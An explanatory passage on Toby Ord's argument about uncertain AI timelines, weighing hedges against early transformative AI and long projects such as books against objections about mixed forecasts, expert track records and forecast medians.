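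Ord warns that a government minister might use this uncertainty to pick whichever date is most convenient, since experts consider it possible. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until it's too late to prepare. He would rather see society hedge against AI arriving early, when society would be least ready, while some people work on things that take years to show results, such as new research fields, organisations and books. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have any effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

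He accepts, however, that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, so work done now is worth more, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

One objection to Ord's argument is that he combines forecasts of different events, from fully automated remote work to AI that could take over the world. He defines each event, but mixing them makes the range look wider than anyone's uncertainty about any single event.

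Readers don't have to give all experts equal weight just because the experts disagree. If some groups have repeatedly predicted that AI would gain abilities later than it did, their late dates for those abilities should count for less. However, the track records cover only a few years, so they justify narrowing the range of dates a little.

The more practical objection is that two broad forecasts can still call for different plans. The forecast in the table gave a 63% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2033, so a project that pays off only then would keep about 37% of its expected value, compared with 80% for Ord's book. The median still matters when choosing a project, although Ord could reply that some long projects are several times as valuable as the next best option and would be worth starting even at 37%.
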